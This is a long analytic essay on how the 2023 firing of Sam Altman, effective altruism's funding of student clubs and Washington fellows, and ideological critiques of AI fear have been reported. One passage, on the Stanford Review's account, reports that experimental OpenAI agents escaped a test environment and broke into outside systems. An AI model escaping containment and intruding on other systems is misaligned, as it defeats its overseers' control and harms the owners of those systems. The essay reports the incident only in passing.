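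The deposition gives reasons to doubt the memo itself. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her stories with the other people involved. For example, he wrote that Altman's previous employer had pushed him out for similar behaviour, a claim Murati had heard from a colleague and passed on. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Some of the accusations may therefore be wrong or exaggerated. That matters a great deal for whether Altman deserved to be fired, but much less for why the board fired him, since the directors acted on what they believed.

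### Distrust and fear of AI

Some of the alleged lies, however, were about safety. In one incident, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had reviewed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* called this one of the red flags that led to the firing. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model posed no huge risk. She objected because the company needed to make a habit of following its own rules before it built something more dangerous.

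WilmerHale's finding about product safety is compatible with this, because a director can think GPT-4 is harmless and still be alarmed that the chief executive misreports which safety checks it has passed.

The witnesses often connected Altman's honesty with the danger of AI. In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever told another director that Altman was the wrong person to have "his finger on the button". At the trial he said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the safe creation of AI as capable as people, according to a Reuters report carried by 97.9 WEVE. McCauley worried about weak oversight when the stakes "were going to get a lot higher".

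If the directors had trusted Altman, they would probably have kept him, however quickly he was releasing products. None of them has named a product they wanted to stop, and WilmerHale found that the pace of development was not a reason for the firing. If Altman had been just as evasive at an accounting software company, his executives' complaints might still have led the directors to fire him. But they would have had less reason to act so quickly, or to persist once the staff revolted.

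The directors' distrust of Altman was the direct cause of the firing, and fear of AI probably made them less willing to tolerate a chief executive they distrusted, though any one director may not have separated the two motives. Effective altruism's influence was less direct. It may have shaped how Toner and McCauley thought about the danger of AI, but Sutskever reached the same conclusion without it. OpenAI's structure also required directors to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success.

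Effective altruism may have mattered more as something Altman's side feared. The Journal later reported that, shortly before the firing, executives in a Slack channel that included Sutskever discussed the need to get rid of the company's associations with the movement. Mowshowitz argues that this kind of suspicion led Altman to move against Toner, and so to tell the lie that helped lose him the board's trust. This is plausible, but Toner's paper gave Altman a reason to be angry with her whatever he thought of effective altruism. She also says the directors were seriously discussing his dismissal by then.

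### The talks with Anthropic

The best evidence for a plot comes from the days after the firing. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all.

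OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, used the deposition to connect the people involved, asking Sutskever about Toner's past at Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's association with it, his marriage to Daniela Amodei, and her position at Anthropic. Those ties may well explain why Toner was open to a merger with Anthropic, but they are poor evidence of why she had voted to fire Altman a day or two earlier. Sutskever didn't know which side had proposed the merger, and the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Messages from before 17 November about handing OpenAI to Anthropic would be stronger evidence that the merger was a motive for firing Altman, but none came out in Sutskever's testimony.

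Toner's remark about destroying the company sounds fanatical out of context, though it was close to what OpenAI had told the public since its founding, that the mission came before the company's survival. Sutskever could imagine extreme cases in which she would have been right, but he was sure this wasn't one of them.

### How the explanation lasted

Hagey reported that the directors had stayed quiet partly to protect Murati, the source of much of their evidence. Because of their silence, the first explanation had few rivals for several months. Newspapers had reported that effective altruism drove directors to fire Altman because he wasn't taking AI safety seriously enough, and a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis repeated the claim, qualified with "reportedly".

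Fuller evidence then came out piecemeal, much of it in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's treatment of its charitable mission. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it did not have to decide why the board had fired Altman.

Even outlets that covered the later evidence kept some of the old explanation. Fortune (2024) reported Toner's statement that the problem with her paper was that Altman lied about it afterwards. A year later, Fortune (2025) attributed the firing to concerns about his leadership and communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety". This account leaves out effective altruism and is closer to the testimony than accounts of a fervent belief, but it gives safety more prominence than either WilmerHale or Toner did.

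## Reporting on campus recruiting and influence in Washington

In July 2023, Nitasha Tiku reported in *The Washington Post* that wealthy donors were recruiting students at elite universities to work on AI risk. In October, Brendan Bordelon began a series in *Politico* about AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies who were paid by some of the same donors. Together, they described a path from a donor's grant to a student club or fellowship, then to a job, and finally to government policy. Both could prove that the grants existed, but it was much harder to show that the grants had changed a policy.

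### Student clubs

Tiku's *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* centers on Gabriel Mukobi, who had just graduated from Stanford. He had cared most about farm animals, and at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club, watched AI improve quickly, and in 2022 announced a new group called Stanford AI Alignment. He illustrated his plan for the group with a tree, where a broad group of students was the soil and he would "funnel" the most promising up into the trunk. He also planned to avoid approaching "unaligned AI professors".

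Mukobi advertised the group's seminar to student mailing lists with an offer of free bubble tea. His email didn't mention effective altruism or longtermism, but it warned of human extinction, so students who came for the tea knew what the seminar was about. His approach seems to only partly match the funnel Gleiberman described, in which people join for one cause and end up working on another.

Tiku wrote that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into a "pipeline of talent", and that student leaders could get as much as $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. One of the funder's employees answered in *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, a thread on the movement's forum. The half-billion was a fair figure for everything Open Philanthropy had spent on AI in eight years, but less than 5% of it had gone to student groups and courses:

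$500 million × 0.05 = $25 million

That is about $3 million a year. The $80,000 was the full-time rate for someone who took a year off to organise in an expensive city, and most grants were far smaller. One American organiser's typical budget was about $7,500 for food, books, software and a retreat.

Even $3 million a year is a lot for student clubs, and it helps explain why AI safety groups appeared on about 20 campuses in eighteen months. It explains the students' beliefs less well, because during the same period ChatGPT came out and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, left Google to warn about AI. Steve Luby, an epidemiologist who taught a Stanford class on human extinction, told Tiku that nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be worried. His co-teacher, Paul Edwards, still thought climate change was the bigger threat, and objected that the students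 got their ideas from online forums, where "the academic world is being cut out".

Tiku reported that the clubs helped members find jobs at AI start-ups and nonprofits, but she didn't count how many members got one. Mukobi was starting a master's degree. The clubs have not grown steadily since then. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) opens at the first general meeting of a "revived" effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania.

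### The Horizon fellows

Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* is mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology experts to work temporarily in government offices and think tanks. He wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies.

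Bordelon counted more than a dozen AI fellows. Some were at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and others at think tanks such as RAND. Three worked for the senators whom Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, relied on most for AI legislation, although one of the three specialised in biosecurity. Bordelon asked the congressional offices what the fellows did:

| Office | What it told Politico |
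|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich | The AI fellow works under senior aides, and the senator decides policy |
| Senator Mike Rounds | No reply |
| Senator Todd Young | The biosecurity fellow has "limited involvement in AI policymaking" |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | Would not say whether the fellow, who came from OpenAI, was helping with his licensing plan |
| House Science Committee | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's AI priorities |
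| Senate Commerce Committee | The fellow worked largely on a law about computer chips and has since joined the staff |

Photographs also showed two of the fellows at a closed Senate meeting with the heads of technology companies. This proves they had access and makes some influence likely, but Bordelon did not identify a clause that any of them wrote.

Open Philanthropy and Horizon denied directing the fellows. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it had played no "active role in screening, training, or placement", even while it paid the fellows itself. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said the programme had no policy goals, did not test applicants' beliefs about AI, and did not send fellows to particular offices. He didn't answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

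Bordelon found an August 2022 document that weakens the denial about screening. In it, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also promised ideological diversity and said applicants need not hold any particular worldview. This was a preference rather than a test, but it could still fill a small programme with like-minded people.

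Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought the arrangement was wrong whatever the fellows believed, because they worked on subjects in which their funder had an interest. Two months later he made much the same objection to funding by technology companies. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were paying about 35% of the cost of six more AI fellows in the Senate. A former Microsoft executive had proposed the programme over dinner. Heinrich and Rounds each took one of these fellows and a Horizon fellow, and Horizon gave the programme $150,000. Congress had closed its own technology office in 1995, and its members were now accepting help from almost anyone who offered it.

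### Extinction, present harms and licensing

Bordelon and the critics he quoted accused Open Philanthropy's network of drawing Congress's attention to the risk of extinction and away from the harms AI was already causing, and of favouring the leading AI companies.

His evidence for the steering was good, though it came mainly from RAND. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist there, emailed a plan to require licences for advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said the plan wasn't final. That same month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk, which its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend as he saw fit. In September Alstott testified before a Senate panel, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony like his had "underscored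 the fright that exists in my soul".

The argument about present harms was mostly a prediction. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would pay only brief attention to AI, so "we get one shot". RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could discuss both kinds of danger at once. That is true of analysts, but it doesn't address Venkatasubramanian's concern about Congress's limited attention.

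Raji objected to licensing because only a few companies could afford to comply, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Levine answered that the rules would cover only the most powerful models and so would burden rich companies while sparing start-ups. Both could be right, since a small company would escape the rules at first but would have to meet them as soon as it tried to catch up. The companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman had asked Congress for it, while Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, had said in June 2023 that it "looks like picking winners".

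### What became of the policies

The clearest success for people in the network was President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023. Politico's newsletter *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) reported that RAND had influenced the order and that some RAND staff worried about the organization's ties to the movement's donors. Days before Biden signed it, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's work had "informed" a coming executive action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

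Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later noted in a letter to Matheny that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He also cited Politico's finding that RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on the most powerful models. RAND's spokesman described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

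In this case, money from Open Philanthropy did reach people who helped write policy, but through a think tank rather than the fellows in Congress. But the order required companies to report on their most powerful models, not to get a licence. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Licensing did worse in Congress. Politico's 2024 article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that IBM and Meta were leading a campaign against strict safety rules, joined by Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House's AI task force, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. His Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, had said in 2023 that AI "freaked" him out, but now wanted to know exactly what threat a law would stop. *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch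 to educate Congress*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, cited lawmakers and lobbyists who judged the industry's campaign a success because no bill to regulate AI was moving.

That record doesn't support the crowding-out claim very well. If fear of extinction had displaced concern about present harms, Congress should have acted on the first and neglected the second. It passed no general regulation of either kind of risk, and one narrow law it passed, the Take It Down Act of 2025, addressed the present harm of sexual images shared without consent, including fakes made with AI. Venkatasubramanian could still say that the argument over extinction wasted the one shot, but the industry's lobbyists, who opposed both kinds of rule, are a simpler explanation.

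Later fights also divided the companies that licensing was supposed to help. Sludge (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had supplied a large part of the $125 million behind Leading the Future, a political committee that supports the AI industry's preferred candidates. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator whose RAISE Act set safety standards for AI (Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Anthropic was funding a rival committee. Altman's support for licences in 2023 may have been sincere, or it may have been easy to offer while Congress was only talking.

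The Trump administration itself came closest to imposing a licence. In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put export controls on Anthropic's models, "effectively creating a licensing regime", according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The company had to take down its Fable and Mythos models. Because the controls targeted one company, they are a poor test of Raji's argument about compliance costs, but they do show that close ties to the movement's donors did not protect Anthropic.

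Trump's administration also returned to some of the safety policy it had mocked. In June 2025, it removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that, less than a year later, the renamed body was preparing to review models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Officials who despised effective altruism had arrived at a policy effective altruists wanted, so the same policy under Biden need not have come from a donor's influence. But people with ties to the movement had helped to build the institute, and Trump's officials would have had less to work with if it had never existed.

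### Whether the network "took over Washington"

The headline was wrong, but reporters seldom write their own headlines. Bordelon's text claimed, more carefully and correctly, that a network was pushing Congress to focus on long-term risks. He found a dozen or so fellows, but companies and other groups hired 2,136 people to lobby on AI that same year, according to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*.

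The comparison somewhat understates the fellows' influence, because a fellow works in a senator's office and may draft the memo that the senator reads, while most lobbyists have to wait for a meeting. But industry can reach staff too. Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) described how a technology nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules. AI lobbying spending reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

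By then, Trump was taking advice from the network's opponents. Fortune (2025) called the launch of his AI plan that July a "victory lap" for accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and named David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, as their leader in Washington. The network had not taken over the capital, since one election was enough to end its influence there.

### From investigation to accusation

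Other writers stated Bordelon's findings more strongly than he had. Four days after his article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a *Fortune* newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. But Bordelon had found much of his evidence on Horizon's public website. The following March, the *New York Post* said the movement was "secretly placing followers at heart of Biden's White House".

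Cruz cited both Bordelon and the *Post* when he opened an investigation in July 2024. In his letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he asked for the names and duties of all its outside-funded staff. The request was reasonable because agencies didn't have to report such appointments centrally. But he also concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing Biden's AI policy from the inside and advancing an "anti-competitive agenda". In the later letter to RAND he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which it has never been; its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

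Cruz also used the story against some of its sources. Raji and Venkatasubramanian had complained to Bordelon that the network distracted Congress from biased algorithms, but Cruz dismissed "algorithmic discrimination" as an alarmist phrase that officials used to justify policing AI. By December he was asking the Justice Department to investigate whether a British research group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024)).

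In 2025, the *Washington Examiner*, a conservative newspaper, updated Bordelon's work with an article on Horizon. It reported new funding figures, including $11.8 million that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023, and tried to connect fellows to limits on selling advanced chips to China. Horizon's profiles described one fellow "supporting export controls" at a House committee and another researching them at the Commerce Department. A third had worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones. Banks's office wouldn't say whether the fellow had worked on the bill, and Congress left it out of the final defence law that year.

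This is better evidence about the fellows than Bordelon had, because it describes their work. It also makes the movement look less partisan than its opponents claim. The Washington Examiner found that Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican offices and six Democratic ones, and at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Many national security hawks wanted the same controls for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Someone close to Horizon said fellows held a wide range of views, and some had published essays criticising predictions of an AI apocalypse.

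A second investigation, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), used government records. It reported that Matheny, while working in Biden's White House, had hired Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $97 million. Buchanan then helped design the restrictions on chip exports, which Anthropic later asked Trump to keep.

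The records both support and weaken the story. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so a donor was not paying for a White House adviser. Buchanan said he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The paper was more careful than most later accusers, acknowledging that donors often support people who already agree with them and that the ties didn't prove anyone had given him orders.

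A month later, the same newspaper's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (Washington Examiner, 2026) asked whether Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter campaigning for AI regulation through a group called Humans First, was the movement's "witting or unwitting" conservative face. Kremer would probably struggle to disprove a charge that applies whether or not she knew she was playing that role.

### The *Stanford Review*'s network

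In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the *Stanford Review* in October 2026, Justin Wang made the bolder claim that there was a premeditated effort to win support for a government-ordered slowdown. His account begins on 21 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Two days later, Lieu and Obernolte each introduced an AI bill. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with help from the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

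The order of events is weak evidence of premeditation, since Wang doesn't suggest that effective altruists arranged the escape. Lieu said he acted because of it, which is more plausible than a hidden plan, given that he had asked in 2024 for proof of a specific threat. Wang points out that Anthropic is among both congressmen's top contributors. That could have made them more willing to listen, but it doesn't explain why they acted that week.

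The personal links Wang reports vary in strength. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has real ties to effective altruism. He spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later directed work at Longview Philanthropy, a grant adviser close to the movement. Wang also cites Longview's grant from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund closed in 2022 and Hedley didn't join Longview until 2024. Wang counts forum accounts as links too, though anyone can open one.

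Wang's evidence about Hedley's colleague Steven Adler is weaker. Adler gave money to a political committee that gets most of its funds from a group Anthropic supports, and Wang takes this as a tie to the company. But Adler also harshly criticised Anthropic in *Fortune*. Wang relied mostly on where people had worked and whom they had given money to, while Bordelon had a leaked email and responses from the offices he wrote about.

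### The Trump administration's campaign

By the time Wang's article appeared, the federal government had been attacking effective altruism for six weeks. In mid-September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, a department under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

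Beatrice Nolan and Forlini argued in *Fortune* that officials were using a culture war to discredit broader worries about AI before those worries led to legislation. They noted that effective altruists were an easy target because 70% of those in a 2024 survey leaned left. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm" the military. In February, his department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop contract terms limiting the use of its AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

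The campaign made its fullest case in a memo that circulated in the White House that month. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that a political adviser outside the government had written it with Trump in mind. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser also named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the network's builders and called their family ties "The Anthropic knot".

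Some of this has a basis, since donors did build a pipeline, as Tiku had reported, and the family ties are real. But even the memo's author did not directly tie Dario Amodei to the things it condemns, which include abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds. Curi and Caputo also quoted an official who said Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump, which is a reason to avoid a meeting but is not evidence of who shaped AI policy.

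Peter Singer, whose drowning child argument helped inspire the movement, replied in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*. He noted that donors had given $1.4 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, which expects the money to save more than 340,000 lives. Many of those lives are abroad, so his figures don't contradict the line about foreigners. They reflect the belief the adviser was objecting to, that a foreigner's life matters as much as an American's.

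The memo is least convincing on why AI leaders wanted a slowdown. Altman also called for one that September, even though three years earlier his own side had blamed effective altruists for getting him fired.

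## Accounts that treat fear of AI as an ideology or a cult

Trump's officials began attacking effective altruism as an ideology in September 2026, but critics on the left had been making a more detailed version of the charge since 2023. Some traced fear of AI to older movements that hoped to perfect or replace the human species. Others described a small social world, centred on the Bay Area, whose members worked, lived and slept together. Much of this reporting is good, but readers can easily conclude from it that the danger is imaginary, which the reporting does not show.

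### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the word TESCREAL in 2023, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded. They were writing a paper on why so many people want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The same few names kept turning up in one movement after another, and listing every movement each time had become unmanageable. The letters stand for seven of them:

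| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to radically enhance themselves |
| Extropianism | The first organised form of transhumanism, from the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | A machine that can improve itself will quickly far surpass people |
| Cosmism | People should remake themselves, settle space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People should learn to reason as well as they possibly can |
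| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority |

Torres set out the history in a live conversation with Gebru, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* It begins with the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted people with traits they valued to have more children and other people to have fewer. Some of them imagined a superior species that would come after the best possible human. From the 1970s, genetic engineering seemed to offer a faster route than breeding, and modern transhumanism emerged in the late 1980s and early 1990s. AI later became part of the same hope. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* reports the paper's conclusion that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI,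 and that the movement uses talk of "safety" to escape accountability.

Nick Bostrom is their best example. He took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s, helped to found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (Torres, 2023) starts a series of articles with a racist email that Bostrom wrote as a student in 1996 and has apologised for. Torres was a longtermist for years and knows these circles well. The links are real, but they are mostly between prominent people and do little to explain why a student who joined an AI safety club in 2022 was worried.

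A bigger problem is that the thesis doesn't explain why some people fear AI. Torres includes accelerationists as well as "doomers" in the TESCREAL group, and says they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. Ben Goertzel, whom Torres considers the leading modern cosmist, later mocked the publicity around Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. If people who dread AGI and people who long for it share the same intellectual origins, those origins can't be what makes some of them afraid. They could explain why both groups think AGI is possible and enormously important, which is close to Karen Hao's point about their common bible.

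Ozy Brennan accepts that much in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, and compares the idea of TESCREAL to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman. In Brennan's view the real dispute is about facts, because whether someone worries more about AI or the climate depends on whether they think AI could wipe out humanity within 30 years.

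Brennan goes too far in adding that the philosophy hardly matters. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan says that risk should make most people care somewhat more about the climate, but should make a longtermist consider a temporary ban on airplanes. The probability is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the philosophy.

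Gebru's own complaint is more practical. More than ten years ago, someone back from an effective altruism conference told her that AI was the most important problem even if the chance of disaster was minuscule. She thought this was ridiculous, but the people who believed it were then on the fringe of her field, so she could ignore them. Later they were funding the field, and companies such as Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from the movement's donors. She felt they were stopping her from doing her job. Her objection to how donors distribute power in a field is reasonable, and would be even if transhumanism had no connection to eugenics.

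### Becker's *More Everything Forever*

Adam Becker, a science journalist, tells a similar history in *More Everything Forever*, but he also argues that the beliefs are false. He criticises the hope of an endlessly growing society in space, with superintelligent machines to meet its needs, as an "ideology of technological salvation". In a favourable review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, the political scientist Farrell (2025) explains this ideology as the belief that once people have aligned AI, technology will take care of everything else.

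Becker visited Trajan House in Oxford, where he interviewed Ord but not MacAskill. He also met Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute who wears a medallion for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them. Becker concludes that fear of death drives effective altruists and rationalists. The medallion is decent evidence about Sandberg's motives, but much weaker evidence about those of thousands of people who have not arranged to be frozen.

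His better arguments don't depend on anyone's motives. One comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who questions whether preventing extinction would really secure an immense future. Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. Suppose that the risk stayed that high in every later century. The number of centuries humanity could expect to survive would be:

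5/6 + (5/6)² + (5/6)³ + … = 5

If people somehow made the present century perfectly safe and the risk then returned, the total would be:

1 + 5 = 6

All that effort would gain one century, not millions of years. Longtermists therefore have to assume that the danger will fall almost to zero and stay there, and Thorstad finds no good evidence for this. They sometimes reply that a well-aligned AI would keep the risk low, which he considers highly speculative. His objection seriously weakens the argument from enormous numbers of future people, but it offers little reassurance to someone who doesn't want to die this century.

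Becker's evidence about AI has aged less well. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed* reports that he asked ChatGPT whether the Great Wall of China was the only artificial structure visible from Spain. It answered that the Eiffel Tower and the skyscrapers of Dubai were visible too. He expected such mistakes to continue until an AI understood how words relate to the world, and thought that training on more data might make some models worse. A year after his book came out, Anthropic withheld a model from the public because it might find and exploit unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems, a danger a model can pose even if it still makes mistakes like the one about Spain.

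Becker later reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for *The Atlantic* under the title "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, thought the book deserved the review. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* points out that in the early 2000s Yudkowsky said his own team would probably build a superintelligence around 2008 or 2010. This criticism is fairer than the article's title suggests, and it is a good reason to distrust his dates, but it doesn't show that nobody will ever build one.

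Farrell, who liked Becker's book, stressed that these visions are "not inherently stupid". He compared them to the Calvinist fear of damnation, which the sociologist Max Weber thought had helped start modern capitalism. He suggested that AI's early breakthroughs might never have happened without these visions. He was more worried that a "monocultural community" had captured the debate about AI. Journalists who went to look at the community itself shared this concern.

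### Reports from inside the community

In February 2023, TIME reported that seven women connected to effective altruism had described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. It checked the women's accounts against messages and documents from the time, and with people they had told soon afterwards. Several said that men who controlled jobs and grants had pressed younger women into polyamorous relationships. A former data scientist in the movement guessed that about 30% of its members were polyamorous, but no survey existed.

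Ellen Huet's feature for *Bloomberg Businessweek* followed in March and drew on interviews with eight women in the overlapping communities of rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Five women alleged sexual assault or misconduct. At least two women, Keerthana Gopalakrishnan and Sonia Joseph, appear in both articles, so adding the totals could count some women twice.

TIME's most detailed case concerns a shared house in San Francisco, where roughly a third of the residents were effective altruists. Two women accused one of its leaders of sexual misconduct, which he denied. The other residents opened a shared document to discuss what to do. One wrote that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, so the chance of living with someone who had done something horrible was between 27% and 96%. These figures fit a house of about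 31 people:

1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 27%

1 − 0.90³¹ ≈ 96%

The arithmetic is right, but it gives the chance that at least one of 31 strangers has done something horrible, while the residents had to decide about one man whom two women had accused. They brought in a mediator, who recommended that both the man and the woman who had reported the complaint give up running the house, but only the man did.

The Centre for Effective Altruism accepted that harassment happened but questioned whether the movement was to blame. Julia Wise, who handled complaints there, told TIME that she had received about 20 a year for seven years:

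20 × 7 = 140

The complaints ranged from uncomfortable remarks to serious allegations, and she could not calculate a rate from them because the movement has no list of members. She also asked how anyone could separate a community problem from "a Bay Area problem". The question is fair, but an organisation that had been collecting complaints for seven years could have surveyed people to find out. After the articles, the Centre said it would collect data on women's experiences.

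Some individuals did face consequences. One woman had told TIME that an influential effective altruist arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, expected her to stay at his home, and made a sexual comment to her there. The man identified himself on the movement's forum that month and resigned as a trustee of Effective Ventures' British arm. Huet reported an older case at the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist training organisation. In 2018 two people accused one of its volunteers of abusing them. A committee there had investigated earlier claims against him and largely cleared him, calling him "an ally". After an outcry the organisation apologised, dissolved the committee and banned him.

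Effective altruists who discussed Huet's article complained that many of its cases were years old, involved rationalists, and had already led to bans. All three points are true of the 2018 case. Others replied that most victims never tell anyone in authority, let alone a reporter, so journalists would have found only a fraction of the cases. One of TIME's sources, writing as Lucretia, later published her story "without media distortions", but she added to the allegations rather than withdrawing them. A woman who worked at the Centre has since described sexual harassment by a colleague there, which led to two outside legal reviews and a settlement.

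The harassment matters whether or not AI is dangerous, but Huet linked it to fear of AI by reporting how people responded when women complained. Peers dismissed allegations against leading men as small flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse, and one woman was told that her complaint was holding back AI safety. Qiaochu Yuan, a former rationalist who left a mathematics doctorate because he feared AI, told Huet that people will do "all sorts of crazy stuff" if they believe it will help prevent the end of the world. These accounts are the strongest evidence in either article that fear of AI itself did harm.

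Andrew Marantz wrote about the same world more gently in "Among the A.I. Doomsayers", published in *The New Yorker* in March 2024. One of his main subjects was Katja Grace, the Berkeley researcher behind the survey of AI experts that Dylan Matthews had cited in 2022. Effective altruists found the article honest, balanced and even funny, and noted that it took no side on whether AI was dangerous. Paul Crowley, who appears in it, complained that Marantz had focused on the people and neglected their ideas. Any profile of a subculture risks this, because a reporter who learns how people talk about catastrophe at a dinner party still has to find out elsewhere how likely it is.

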